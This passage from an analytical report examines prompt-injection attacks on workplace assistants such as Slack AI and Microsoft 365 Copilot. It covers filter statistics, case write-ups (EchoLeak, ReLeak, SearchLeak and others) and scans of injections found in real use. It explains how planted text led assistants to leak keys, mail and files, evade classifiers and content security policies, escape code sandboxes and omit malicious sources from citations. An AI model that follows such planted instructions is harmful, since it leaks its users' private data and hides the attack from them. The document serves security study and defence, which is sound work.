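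The formula assumes that every scenario is equally easy to attack, but some may be much harder than others. Suppose attacks have a 10% chance of success in half of all scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average for one attempt is still 5%, but after twenty attempts the success rate is 44%, not the 64% given by the formula, and it can never exceed 50%. Whenever the chance varies between scenarios, the formula overestimates the effect of repetition if it uses the average.

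An attacker who learns from failures raises the success rate over repeated attempts, because later attempts have a better chance than earlier ones. A company therefore can't calculate its risk over hundreds of attempts from a single-attempt rate. Someone has to measure it, as Anthropic did with 200 attempts on Opus 4.6.

### Why three filters can fail together

Suppose a company puts three filters in a row and each misses 10% of attacks. If their errors were independent, all three would miss

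0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one attack in a thousand. But the correct calculation uses the chance that the second filter misses an attack *that the first has already missed*, and then the chance that the third misses one that got past both. Those chances are likely to be higher than 10%. Filters often learn from similar collections of attacks, so wording that is unfamiliar to one may be unfamiliar to all of them.

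For example, suppose that 10% of attacks use unusual wording, which each filter misses 90% of the time. Each filter misses only about 1.1% of the other attacks, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. Even if the filters make their errors independently within each group, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.011³ ≈ 0.073.

About 73 attacks in a thousand now get through, instead of one. Testing each filter separately would not reveal this increase, because each filter's miss rate is the same in both cases.

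The filters do worse against an attacker who adapts. An attacker who discovers the unusual wording will stop using ordinary wording, and 73% of attacks will then get past all three filters. The attacker can also keep revising one text until it passes every filter, after which its chance of passing the first no longer helps predict its chance of passing the others. Whether the attacker can do this depends partly on feedback, since a draft is easier to fix if the system reveals which filter stopped it.

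Adding a filter can still help, especially if it works differently from the others. A detector that scans the email and one that monitors the model's activations may share fewer weaknesses than two text classifiers trained on the same examples. To find out, a company would have to run the same attacks against the whole chain of filters, count how many get through, and then let attackers revise the ones that were blocked.

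### Making attacks more expensive

Defenders can argue that a filter is useful even if it doesn't stop every attack. Shi and colleagues say most defences make manipulation much harder and require attackers to use more resources, though it remains possible in theory. In Gray Swan's competition, attackers needed about 12 attempts per success on average at a success rate of 8.5%, and about 200 at a rate of 0.5%.

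Outsiders who send emails to a company also learn less than contestants do. They usually can't see the assistant's reply, so they may not know whether a filter removed the instruction, the assistant ignored it or the employee never asked for a summary. And failed attempts can leave evidence. If Microsoft's Defender quarantines a suspicious email, for instance, the security team can look for others like it and block the sender.

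The benefit of catching repeated attempts is easy to estimate with invented figures. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 50% chance of getting the sender blocked, and otherwise fails unnoticed. The chance of succeeding before the block is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9%.

A sender who kept trying would almost certainly succeed eventually without blocking. If senders were blocked, the attacker would need an average of 11 accounts for one success, and ten accounts would give a 61% chance. Blocking works best where new accounts are hard to get, as with employees or invited guests in Slack. It is less effective against email from outside, because new addresses are easy to create. A limit on attempts per hour has a similar weakness unless it also covers attempts from different addresses.

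Attackers can practise on their own account on the same platform, where the target company won't see their drafts. The vendor may still notice an account that submits hundreds of slightly different drafts. Practice doesn't guarantee success. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, some failed the second time, although at least half still worked on the more resistant Claude and GPT models.

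Once a vendor learns of a working attack, it can also respond for all its customers at once. Gavish explains that Google, for example, can block known wording with a simple text pattern. Such a block most hinders an attacker who planned to send the same text to thousands of people. Shi and colleagues worry most about this kind of attack because it takes few resources and reaches so many users. Blocking known wording offers less protection to a chief executive whose mailbox is valuable enough for someone to write a new attack just for it.

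## Case reports: data leaks demonstrated in deployed products

To steal data through a workplace assistant, an attacker must get planted text into the prompt, get the model to follow it, and get the data past the platform's restrictions on links, images and network traffic. Security researchers have demonstrated complete attacks of this kind in Slack and, more often, in Microsoft's Copilot products.

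### Slack AI, August 2024

In August 2024, Slack AI answered members' questions by searching messages in the private channels they could open and in all public channels, including ones they had never joined. Anyone with an account could therefore get text into a colleague's assistant by posting it in a public channel.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a developer who keeps an API key (a code that lets a program use an online service) in a private channel. An attacker creates a public channel with no other members and posts instructions there. When the developer asks Slack AI for the key, it retrieves both the key and the attacker's instructions. The model follows the instructions and replies with a link whose address contains the key. If the developer clicks the link, the key goes to the attacker's server.

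Slack's access rules worked as designed. The attacker never opened the private channel or needed to know what was in it, because Slack AI used the developer's access. Slack AI displayed the link, which would leak the key if the developer clicked it.

Slack AI was supposed to cite every message that contributed to an answer, which could have warned the developer, but in this demonstration it cited only the developer's own message. The attacker's message also didn't appear on the first page of search results. PromptArmor also made Slack AI show a phishing link to a user who had asked for a summary of a manager's messages, and that time Slack AI cited the attacker's message. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were partly random, so a victim couldn't rely on them to trace an attack.

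On 14 August, the day PromptArmor reported the problem, Slack extended the AI's search to uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents. An attacker might no longer need a Slack account after this change, since an employee could download a PDF with hidden instructions and upload it to Slack. This was a plausible prediction, as PromptArmor had finished its tests before the change. Administrators could turn off the use of files in answers.

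Slack asked for more information twice, then replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It pointed out that every member can search public channels by design. The attacker's message was in a public channel, but the stolen key was in a private one. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem or how serious it was.

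PromptArmor published its findings the next day, and Slack released a patch within hours of learning about the post. In a statement on 21 August, Slack (2024) wrote that someone with an account in the same workspace could "phish users for certain data" under "very limited and specific circumstances". At that time, it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

The attack was limited because it required an account, a question that matched the planted message, and a click. But Slack made its statement only a day after the patch, so it had little time to look for victims. It also didn't explain what the patch changed. Slack now filters web addresses in replies, but it hasn't said whether the filter dates from this case.

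*The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) discusses a warning that Slack may leak private data through a link before anyone clicks it. The warning came from Johann Rehberger, the researcher whose report led Microsoft to block the image route in Copilot. Slack fetches web addresses that people or apps post in a chat so that it can show a preview. If a manipulated agent posts a link containing private data, Slack's request for the preview can send that data to the attacker. Developers can prevent this leak by turning off previews for messages that their apps post.

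### EchoLeak, June 2025

*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Aim Security, a start-up, spent about three months working out how Microsoft 365 Copilot operates internally. In January 2025, Aim Security told Microsoft about a zero-click attack it called EchoLeak.

The attack began with an email, which could come from any address. The victim didn't have to open it, but did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. The technical report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), makes clear that retrieval depends on the user's question, although Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss describes Copilot in Goldman's article as scanning emails in the background. Aim therefore faced the same obstacle as the contestants in LLMail-Inject. It designed its email to match a wide range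 of everyday office questions, and Copilot retrieved it for questions on several topics.

Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the attack could take anything in the model's context, including earlier messages in the chat and documents Copilot had fetched for the answer. Aim had to defeat three protections to get that data out.

Microsoft's injection classifier is meant to stop planted instructions before they reach the model. Aim wrote its instructions as if they were for the employee and never mentioned an AI. Ordinary business emails also ask people to find information and pass it on, so little in the text distinguished the attack from normal email. Ravia also blames a shortage of realistic attacks to train such classifiers on.

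**Link redaction.** Copilot removed links to outside websites from its replies, but it recognised only some of the ways to write a link in Markdown, the formatting language it uses for those replies. A user would still have had to click a link that got through, but the same gap let through images, which a browser loads automatically.

A web page's **content security policy** lists the sites from which the browser may load material. Copilot's list consisted mainly of Microsoft's own sites, so the browser blocked an image from Aim's server. Aim then found services in SharePoint and Teams, both on the list, that would fetch an outside address on request. The SharePoint route worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to a site, while the Teams route required no action from the victim. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the data to the outside server.

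Aim also got Copilot to leave the malicious email out of its sources. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that the victim would have seen at most a broken link or image.

The classifier was a probabilistic defence, and Aim needed only one wording that it missed. The other two protections were fixed rules. The content security policy worked as specified, and the browser never loaded an image directly from an unapproved site. But Microsoft needed to stop private data from reaching an unapproved site by any path, and the policy didn't cover what Teams did with a request after receiving it.

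Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 but found more problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix, which Microsoft made on its own servers, to May. Gruss told Fortune that the five months Microsoft took were on the "(very) high side" for such a flaw, partly because the company needed time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected.

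The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its identifier in the CVE list of known security flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, gives EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. The score reflects how much damage an attack could do and how easy it would be, but not how likely anyone is to try it.

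Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack that criminals could use against a language-model application. Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's report in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of a leak already seen in a dozen products. The basic method was old, and PromptArmor had already used a version of it against Slack. Aim's contribution was to make it work without a click, against several guardrails at once, in a product that thousands of companies used.

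### ReLeak, December 2026

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim's researchers became part of Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the lab published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which presents three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. In each, an outsider sends an email with planted instructions, and Copilot retrieves it while answering an ordinary question. Microsoft's injection defences stopped none of the three, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

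The attacks differ in how the data gets out.

| Exit route | What carried the data | CVE number | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Bing, which fetched an image address containing the data | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |
| Generated file | Microsoft's background processing of a file that Copilot had saved | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Executed code | A direct connection from Copilot's code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |

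The image attack closely resembles EchoLeak but uses Bing instead of Teams. The browser loads an image in Copilot's reply, and Microsoft's own servers forward the data.

In the file attack, Copilot saves a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document that contains a link with private data in its address. Microsoft's systems automatically process new files in OneDrive and SharePoint, which sends the data out. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in Cato's tests the leak happened one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the document. A filter that checked only the reply on the user's screen would have missed the leak. Monitoring employees' computers for suspicious connections would also have missed it, because the request came from Microsoft's servers.

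The code attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which writes and runs Python programs for tasks such as analysing a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from other systems. Cato's researchers broke this isolation and sent data straight to an outside server, although Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox. The flaw's severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a review. Agents that customers build with Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that these agents had the same flaw.

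Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Google uses a similar method to attack its own Gemini model. Cato showed that outsiders can apply the method to a finished product without access to the model behind it.

Microsoft received the reports between 29 July and 20 August 2026. It therefore took 28 to 50 days to patch the sandbox and 83 to 109 days to patch each of the other two flaws. Microsoft made all the fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

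According to the subheading of Faisal's article, Microsoft said that no customers were affected, but the body of the article instead cites Cato, which said only that it knew of none. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which draws on reporting by BleepingComputer, also attributes the weaker statement to Cato. An outside research team can't see most companies' Copilot traffic, so Cato's statement is only limited evidence that nobody used the flaws.

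### Four more attacks on Copilot in 2026

Other researchers found different ways to attack Microsoft's assistants between EchoLeak and ReLeak. *SearchLeak* (2026), from the data security company Varonis, describes the theft of emails, meeting details, files and login codes from Copilot's enterprise search. Varonis also found CoSnitch, which TechRadar covered in August in *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) shows how an attacker can take over a chat about a document. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* concerns an agent that can be extended with add-ons called Skills.

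| | SearchLeak | CoSnitch | ChatMate | Copilot Cowork flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Link that contains a prompt | Malicious link and planted entries in Copilot's memory | Malicious document | Malicious Skill |
| User action | One click | Opening the link | Asking about the document | Using the agent with the Skill |
| Protection that failed | Clean-up of replies; content security policy | Guardrails against data leaks | Code sandbox | Sandbox |
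| Exit route | Image fetched through Bing | Unconfirmed | Two-way connection to the attacker | Connection to the attacker's server |
| Fix | On Microsoft's servers | On Microsoft's servers | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Known exploitation | None | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

SearchLeak began with a link to a genuine Microsoft website, so an employee who checked the address before clicking would have found nothing wrong. The link filled in the search question with the attacker's instructions, which therefore arrived in the part of the prompt meant for the user. Defences that mark or scan retrieved text would not have helped there.

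As a safeguard, Copilot converted any active formatting in its replies to plain text, but only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed each reply as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by the time the conversion ran, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. The content security policy allowed images from Bing, and Bing fetched the attacker's address.

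Microsoft rated SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) critical, but its severity score was 6.5, lower than EchoLeak's 9.3, because the victim had to click a link. That difference may matter less to a company with thousands of employees, since an attacker can send the link to all of them and needs only one to click.

Varonis had used a similar link against Copilot Personal, the consumer version, in an attack called Reprompt. Microsoft learned of it in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), Reprompt kept taking data after the victim closed the chat. SearchLeak later worked on the enterprise version, despite its additional guardrails.

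CoSnitch got its name because Copilot revealed the weakness when the researchers questioned it about itself. The attack also altered Copilot's memory, the information it keeps from one conversation to the next. Microsoft patched the weakness in August as CVE-2026-24301. It is less certain how far the attack affected workplaces. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) lists both Copilot Personal and Microsoft 365 Copilot as affected, but is an AI-generated summary.

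ChatMate and the Cowork flaw let attackers change their requests during the attack, whereas an EchoLeak email had to specify in advance what Copilot should look for. With ChatMate, the attacker could send a prompt, read Copilot's answer and decide what to ask next. The malicious Skill in Cowork likewise fetched commands from the attacker's server and could return Outlook mail, SharePoint files and chat history. An attacker could therefore start without knowing what a company keeps in its files and find out along the way.

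### Which repairs closed more than one exit

In all of these attacks, the assistant had access to private data, read malicious text and had a way to send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Most known fixes blocked one or more ways of sending data out, often just one.

Such a repair can fix one route for leaking data and leave another open. Aim's June 2025 report on EchoLeak listed the sites from which Copilot could load images, including Bing. Microsoft had dealt with the route through Teams, but a year later SearchLeak used Bing. After Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, Cato reported another leak through Bing that summer, which Microsoft patched in November.

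Microsoft hasn't explained publicly which part of SearchLeak it repaired. It could have broken Varonis's attack by moving the clean-up earlier, changing how the search link worked or restricting what Bing would fetch. Only changing Bing or removing it from the list would likely have stopped Cato's image attack as well.

The same weakness has appeared outside Microsoft. In January 2026, Willison described an attack on the email assistant Superhuman AI. A malicious email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones, to the attacker's Google Form. Superhuman's content security policy allowed images from the site that hosts Google Forms, and an image request was enough to submit data to a form. Superhuman treated the report as a high priority and fixed the problem.

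A list of approved sites is safe only if no service on those sites forwards requests to an outsider or stores data where an outsider can read it. This is hard to guarantee for companies the size of Microsoft or Google, whose sites host many services that different teams build and change. A site that is harmless when an engineer approves it may allow data leaks after another team adds a feature.

Google's rule for Gemini is broader because it blocks all images hosted elsewhere. If the rule works as documented, an attacker gains nothing by finding a new service that forwards requests, because the browser has no image to load. However, users can't see outside images in replies, and the rule does not stop data from leaving through a generated file or a program, which were two of the three routes in ReLeak.

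Reddy and Gujral report that after EchoLeak, Microsoft began to strip embedded images and the overlooked type of link from outside content before Copilot read it. They caution that attackers can disguise instructions in other formats. Microsoft also reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in certain contexts. Ravia had written that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak, so even a partial restriction was an improvement.

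The Purview rule against external email, which Microsoft was previewing by July 2026, is a fix of this kind. In a company that had turned it on for everyone, Copilot should never have retrieved Cato's emails, and all three ReLeak attacks would have failed at the first step. But the rule would not have stopped SearchLeak, which came in through a link, or ChatMate, which came in through a document.

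The sandbox patch is harder to judge. If it fully restored the isolation, it stopped every program that Copilot might run from escaping, whatever an attacker asked for. But ChatMate and the Cowork flaw also involved sandbox escapes in Microsoft's assistants in the same year. It is unclear whether the three had a common cause, and a patch for one might not fix the others.

All the attacks exploited the fact that the model processes trusted and untrusted text together, and none of these repairs changed that. Gruss told Fortune that a lasting solution would require either a new design that separates the two or controls added case by case. Microsoft's fixes so far are mostly case-by-case controls.

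### New abilities and new ways out

Faisal points out that as Copilot became able to display images, create files and run code, each ability added another way for data to leak. In 2025, Aim looked for a way to extract data through the reply on the user's screen. By 2026, Cato could also extract it through files that Copilot saved and programs that it ran.

Other features gave attackers new ways in or made attacks last longer. Slack's file search allowed planted text to come from someone without a Slack account. Copilot's memory let CoSnitch store malicious entries for later use, and attackers could deliver instructions packaged as Skills.

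Microsoft's rule that users must start or approve sensitive actions did not prevent the ReLeak attacks. According to Antipov, the victim didn't have to confirm any additional permissions. The rule may cover only obvious acts of communication, such as sending an email. Displaying a picture, saving a document and running a calculation look like ordinary parts of answering a question. Asking for approval each time would make Copilot tedious to use, and users would probably approve a request to save a quarterly report anyway.

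A vendor that adds a feature therefore has to work out every network request the feature could cause, including later requests by other systems. In the file attack, Copilot created the document, but software in OneDrive and SharePoint sent the data out. Copilot's engineers may not know in detail how those systems process a new file. Gruss said EchoLeak was slow to be repaired because Microsoft had trouble bringing the right teams together, which suggests that the problem is practical as well as technical.

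Users can't be expected to notice these leaks either, even if they read every reply and check every source. Slack AI omitted the attacker's message from its citations, and Aim could make Copilot do the same. The ReLeak file attack happened after the conversation ended.

### Why so many of the cases involve Microsoft

Seven of the attacks described above, counting Reprompt, were on Microsoft's assistants, and one was on Slack. The number of published cases depends on how many flaws a product has and on how hard researchers look for them, so these counts don't show that Copilot is seven times as dangerous as Slack.

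Two equally insecure assistants can have different numbers of published cases if researchers study one more closely. If each has ten flaws, for example, researchers might find and publish six in the assistant they study closely and only one in the other.

Copilot has attracted a lot of this attention. Reddy and Gujral report that over 10,000 businesses used it by mid-2024, which makes it a valuable target for researchers as well as criminals. Two teams also found five of the seven Microsoft cases. The team that found EchoLeak later found ReLeak in the same product, and Varonis found Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. Researchers who have spent months learning how a product works can find the next flaw in it more easily than in a competitor's.

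Google's assistants are also vulnerable. Nassi, Cohen and Yair studied attacks on Gemini, and Willison describes a demonstration by PromptArmor in which a poisoned web page caused Antigravity, Google's programming tool, to leak data. Antigravity isn't part of Workspace and has different guardrails, so the demonstration is weak evidence about Gmail or Docs, but it shows that using a Gemini model doesn't by itself prevent such a leak.

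The 2024 Slack attack involved a feature that answered questions using messages. Slackbot can now use tools in other companies' apps, which gives an attacker more possible ways to get data out, but Slack has added guardrails since then. The 2024 attack therefore doesn't show whether today's Slackbot is safer.

Almost all of the people who found these flaws work for companies that sell security products. Ravia's report ends by recommending Aim's guardrails, and PromptArmor follows its account of the Slack flaw with an advertisement for its monitoring service. This commercial interest gives them a reason to choose dramatic demonstrations and call them breakthroughs. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the attacks worked, since Slack and Microsoft patched the flaws in the main cases. Reddy and Gujral work at a university, but their study of EchoLeak relies on Aim's account, so it isn't an independent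 reproduction of the attack.

"No known exploitation" means only that no one has detected any. A vendor can search its logs for victims, which outsiders can't do, but it also benefits from finding none. Both Aim's and Cato's attacks sent data through Microsoft's own services, where a malicious request might be hard to distinguish from normal traffic.

Published cases also leave out failed attacks, so they can't show how often attacks on Copilot succeed in real use. Copilot refused some of the attempts by Cato's agents, and Microsoft's classifier may stop many emails that nobody writes about.

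Vendors also fix some flaws without much public explanation. In *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, Microsoft disclosed another flaw that could expose information and told customers that they didn't need to do anything. Administrators are protected as soon as Microsoft updates its servers, but they have no patch to inspect. Without a technical account, they can't tell whether Microsoft fixed one way of leaking data or a whole class of them.

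## Attacks observed in live use

Researchers have stolen data from Slack AI and Copilot in demonstrations. Outside research, most of the planted instructions counted so far are advertising, pranks or attempts by website owners to keep AI systems away.

### Links that write to an assistant's memory

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. In a 2026 study, Microsoft found companies adding a second, less obvious request to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant has a memory and follows that request, it may favour the company in later conversations. For example, a finance director who clicked such a button might get slanted advice on suppliers weeks later.

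Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools generate the links or supply ready-made code for the button, so a marketing department needs little technical skill to use the method.

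None of the 50 prompts was an attempt at theft, but Microsoft was counting attempts to influence an assistant's memory for promotion, so the result is weak evidence of how often criminals use similar links. Microsoft counted distinct prompts and doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the entry. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour in Copilot no longer occurred.

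### Planted text on public web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) provides the most detailed count. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The addresses made up about half of an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

The search produced 27,860 matches. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles that quote an attack. Manual checks left 12,075 real injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Website operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites, and visitors had added fewer than 2% through comments and similar posts.

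The researchers found another 3,312 injections through two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. The table sorts them by purpose, and because some have more than one purpose, the rows add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Injections | Websites |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
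| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract data | 13 | 10 |

Thirteen of the injections, fewer than one in a thousand, were attempts to extract data. Nine of these targeted the assistant's hidden instructions, and four targeted other secrets. For a company that uses an assistant to screen job applicants, the 48 injections meant to get a candidate recommended are more relevant.

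Few of these texts would have worked. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them by having 13 models summarise the pages in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate reached 8% when small models received only the plain text, which did not show that the instruction was hidden from human readers. In six runs, the model flagged the instruction as malicious but still followed it.

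In April 2026, Google published a scan of Common Crawl, using monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. It searched for known phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each suspicious text belonged on its page, and had people review the results. Google found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search manipulation and text meant to keep AI systems out. It also found a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files, though the example of theft it shows was a website owner's experiment. Google saw little use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

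Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the number of pages, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands.

In March 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks published a classification of injections it had detected on web pages. Instructions to produce irrelevant output made up 28.6%, attempts to destroy data 14.2%, and attempts to get past AI content moderation 9.5%. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, the category closest to data destruction contained about 1% of injections. Palo Alto Networks doesn't publish its totals, and a security company's traffic may contain more malicious sites than a general archive does. The company also rates severity by the requested action, so a command to delete a database counts as critical even if no assistant with database access ever reads the page.

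One of the 12 cases Palo Alto Networks describes in detail was an attempt to get company information. A personal website included a request for contact details, addressed to any AI system working for a company. In another case, a page selling military-style glasses included text meant to make an AI advertising reviewer approve a scam. Palo Alto Networks calls this the first reported malicious case of its kind, but knows of no confirmed instance of such an attack working on a deployed reviewer.

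In the same week as Google's report, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Its ten examples show that such pages exist, but not how common they are. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* nevertheless concludes from the two reports that the web is "slowly but surely filling up" with traps. Google's 32% rise partly supports that conclusion. But when Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of their pages, about two-thirds of the available copies from a year earlier already contained an injection.

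All these scans can miss unfamiliar wording. Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound because they also couldn't detect text inside images, most languages other than English, or pages that show the instruction only to AI systems. A bigger limitation for workplaces is that Common Crawl doesn't include private mailboxes, Slack channels or SharePoint folders, where someone trying to steal from a particular company would probably plant the instruction.

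### Counts from email

Email is closer to the attacks on Copilot, but the counts are harder to interpret. Microsoft (2026) searched emails for invisible characters that can carry instructions to a model. The first version of the search flagged harmless emails containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which use the same characters. After Microsoft excluded the flags, most of the remaining hits came from email-security systems, mailbox providers and people testing the technique.

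On 8 February 2026 the search flagged about 21,000 messages, and the next day it flagged more than 1.3 million. The messages that Microsoft sampled were ordinary phishing emails offering business loans and contained no instructions to an AI, so the sixtyfold increase in hits doesn't show a similar rise in prompt injections. The senders had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters wouldn't recognise the words. Heavy use of the trick continued until mid-May.

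Hidden filler text in fraudulent emails can also inflate counts of prompt injection. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime, wrote in May 2026 that this is the most frequent prompt injection they see. The sender copies text from, for example, an Adidas newsletter or a romance novel, hoping that an AI-based spam filter will judge the whole message harmless. Sublime calls this indirect prompt injection, but the text contains no commands and targets the spam filter, not the recipient's assistant.

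Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" distinct cases in one week, and that Sublime had not seen the method work. Bertiger and Wescott put injections with an explicit command at "less than 1%", but don't say whether that is a share of all emails, malicious emails or suspected injections. They describe attacks on assistants that manage a mailbox as mostly proof of concept.

Another security company, Darktrace, reports that the number of customer installations with signs of possible prompt injection has grown by 90% since it began monitoring in late 2025 (Addison, 2026, *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler*). Addison doesn't give the starting number and acknowledges that Darktrace can't always establish what a case was. The rise could reflect more attacks, more customers or a more sensitive detector.

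Steve Wilson, a security specialist, told ReversingLabs that criminals discuss and sell tools for generating these attacks in underground communities, but he had not seen evidence that they routinely use the technique in email on a large scale. That fits Sublime's account, though neither source gives a rate that a company could apply to its own mailboxes.

### What a company can see for itself

For Copilot, administrators can use the Defender logs that Nakibly describes instead of relying on these outside counts. Defender also raises an alert when an attempt comes from a user, network address or session that it rates as risky. Companies need Defender for Cloud Apps and must connect it to their Office data.

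Defender's investigation and reporting tools show attempts blocked earlier, in incoming email, under a separate label, according to Collab365's *Defender blocks hostile email prompts before Copilot sees them*. A company can use these records to see who is being targeted and which senders to block. But the records contain the classifier's verdicts, so an email classified as harmless produces no warning. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier this way.

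To help detect memory poisoning, Microsoft published queries that search email and Teams messages for AI assistant links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted". Customers with its link-checking service can also see who clicked. A click doesn't prove that the assistant stored anything, so the employee still has to check the saved memories in Copilot's settings. The search words are all English, and the queries miss links that use other words.

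Slack tells administrators that during a security incident they can look up "exactly who asked what" of its AI systems. This record is good evidence of a jailbreak or a request for abusive text, because the user's question is the attack. It is much less useful for investigating planted instructions. In PromptArmor's attack on Slack AI, the record would show a developer making a normal request for their own key. An investigator would also need the messages the assistant retrieved and its reply. Slack promises fuller logs for outside assistants that connect through its MCP server.

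Neither Nakibly nor Slack gives figures for how often the filters are triggered in ordinary work or how often they block something harmless. PGuard's developers tested it on real traffic, but Slack and Microsoft use other filters.

A company could estimate what share of its alerts are false alarms by reviewing a sample of them. Missed attacks are much harder to count, because reviewers would have to find them among the requests that the filter let through. If one in 10,000 of those requests contained an attack, reviewers would have to read 10,000 on average to find one.

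### Why confirmed thefts are so hard to find

None of these companies or researchers names an organisation that lost data through an attack on its workplace assistant. Addison mentions a "handful" of attested victims of prompt injection but doesn't identify them. Addison's two examples are HashJack, a technique for manipulating AI browsers, and ShadowLeak, a ChatGPT flaw that OpenAI has fixed. There are therefore very few, if any, publicly confirmed data thefts from workplace assistants.

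Some reports can make security research look like live attacks. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) has a headline about a "campaign" to steal data from victims, but it describes ReLeak, research by Cato. Similarly, the OECD monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry for CoSnitch, which researchers found and Microsoft patched. Counting headlines or database entries would misclassify both as crimes.

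Criminals may have made few serious attempts at prompt injection. Google points out that attackers weigh the benefits of an attack against the resources it takes, and that injections used to be difficult and unreliable. Bertiger and Wescott don't expect many attacks on mailbox assistants until more people use these assistants. The senders of the loan emails evidently still found it worthwhile to deceive people directly, sending over a million messages a day.

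Guardrails may also deserve some credit, as OWASP argues. If they were stopping many attacks, email security companies should be seeing many blocked attempts, as they do with spam. Sublime sees few explicit commands, which makes a lack of attempts the more likely explanation. But good defences could also have deterred attackers, which is how Bertiger and Wescott interpret their own low figure. Sublime's count might also miss attacks that look like ordinary business email.

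Thefts may also have happened without anyone noticing, because attacks like EchoLeak and ReLeak leave the victim little to see. A company that later finds its data for sale may never connect the leak to an assistant, and one that does may choose not to disclose it.

The lack of public cases is stronger evidence against a large number of thefts than against a small one. If *k* thefts have occurred and each independently has probability *q* of becoming public, the chance that none has become public is (1 − *q*)^*k*. With *q* at 2%, ten thefts would all remain secret 82% of the time and 100 thefts 13% of the time, while 1,000 would almost certainly produce at least one public case. But the thefts may not be independent. If every thief used the same invisible route, even a large number of thefts could all stay hidden.

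"No known exploitation" may also reflect how far back a company can search. Defender's search tool, for example, gives customers up to 30 days of raw data. A company that read about ReLeak on 3 December 2026 and had only those records could search back to early November. Microsoft had patched the code sandbox more than six weeks before that, so the company would have no records from the period when that attack worked. It could check only about the last 8 days before the patch for the file attack, and about the last 12 days before the patch for the image attack.

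## Formal analysis: protections that hold when a filter fails

EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier because its email looked like ordinary business correspondence. Designers can try to build a better classifier, or they can assume that some planted instructions will reach the model and restrict what it can do afterwards. Such restrictions sometimes let an engineer prove that a specified outcome is impossible, instead of counting how often it happens.

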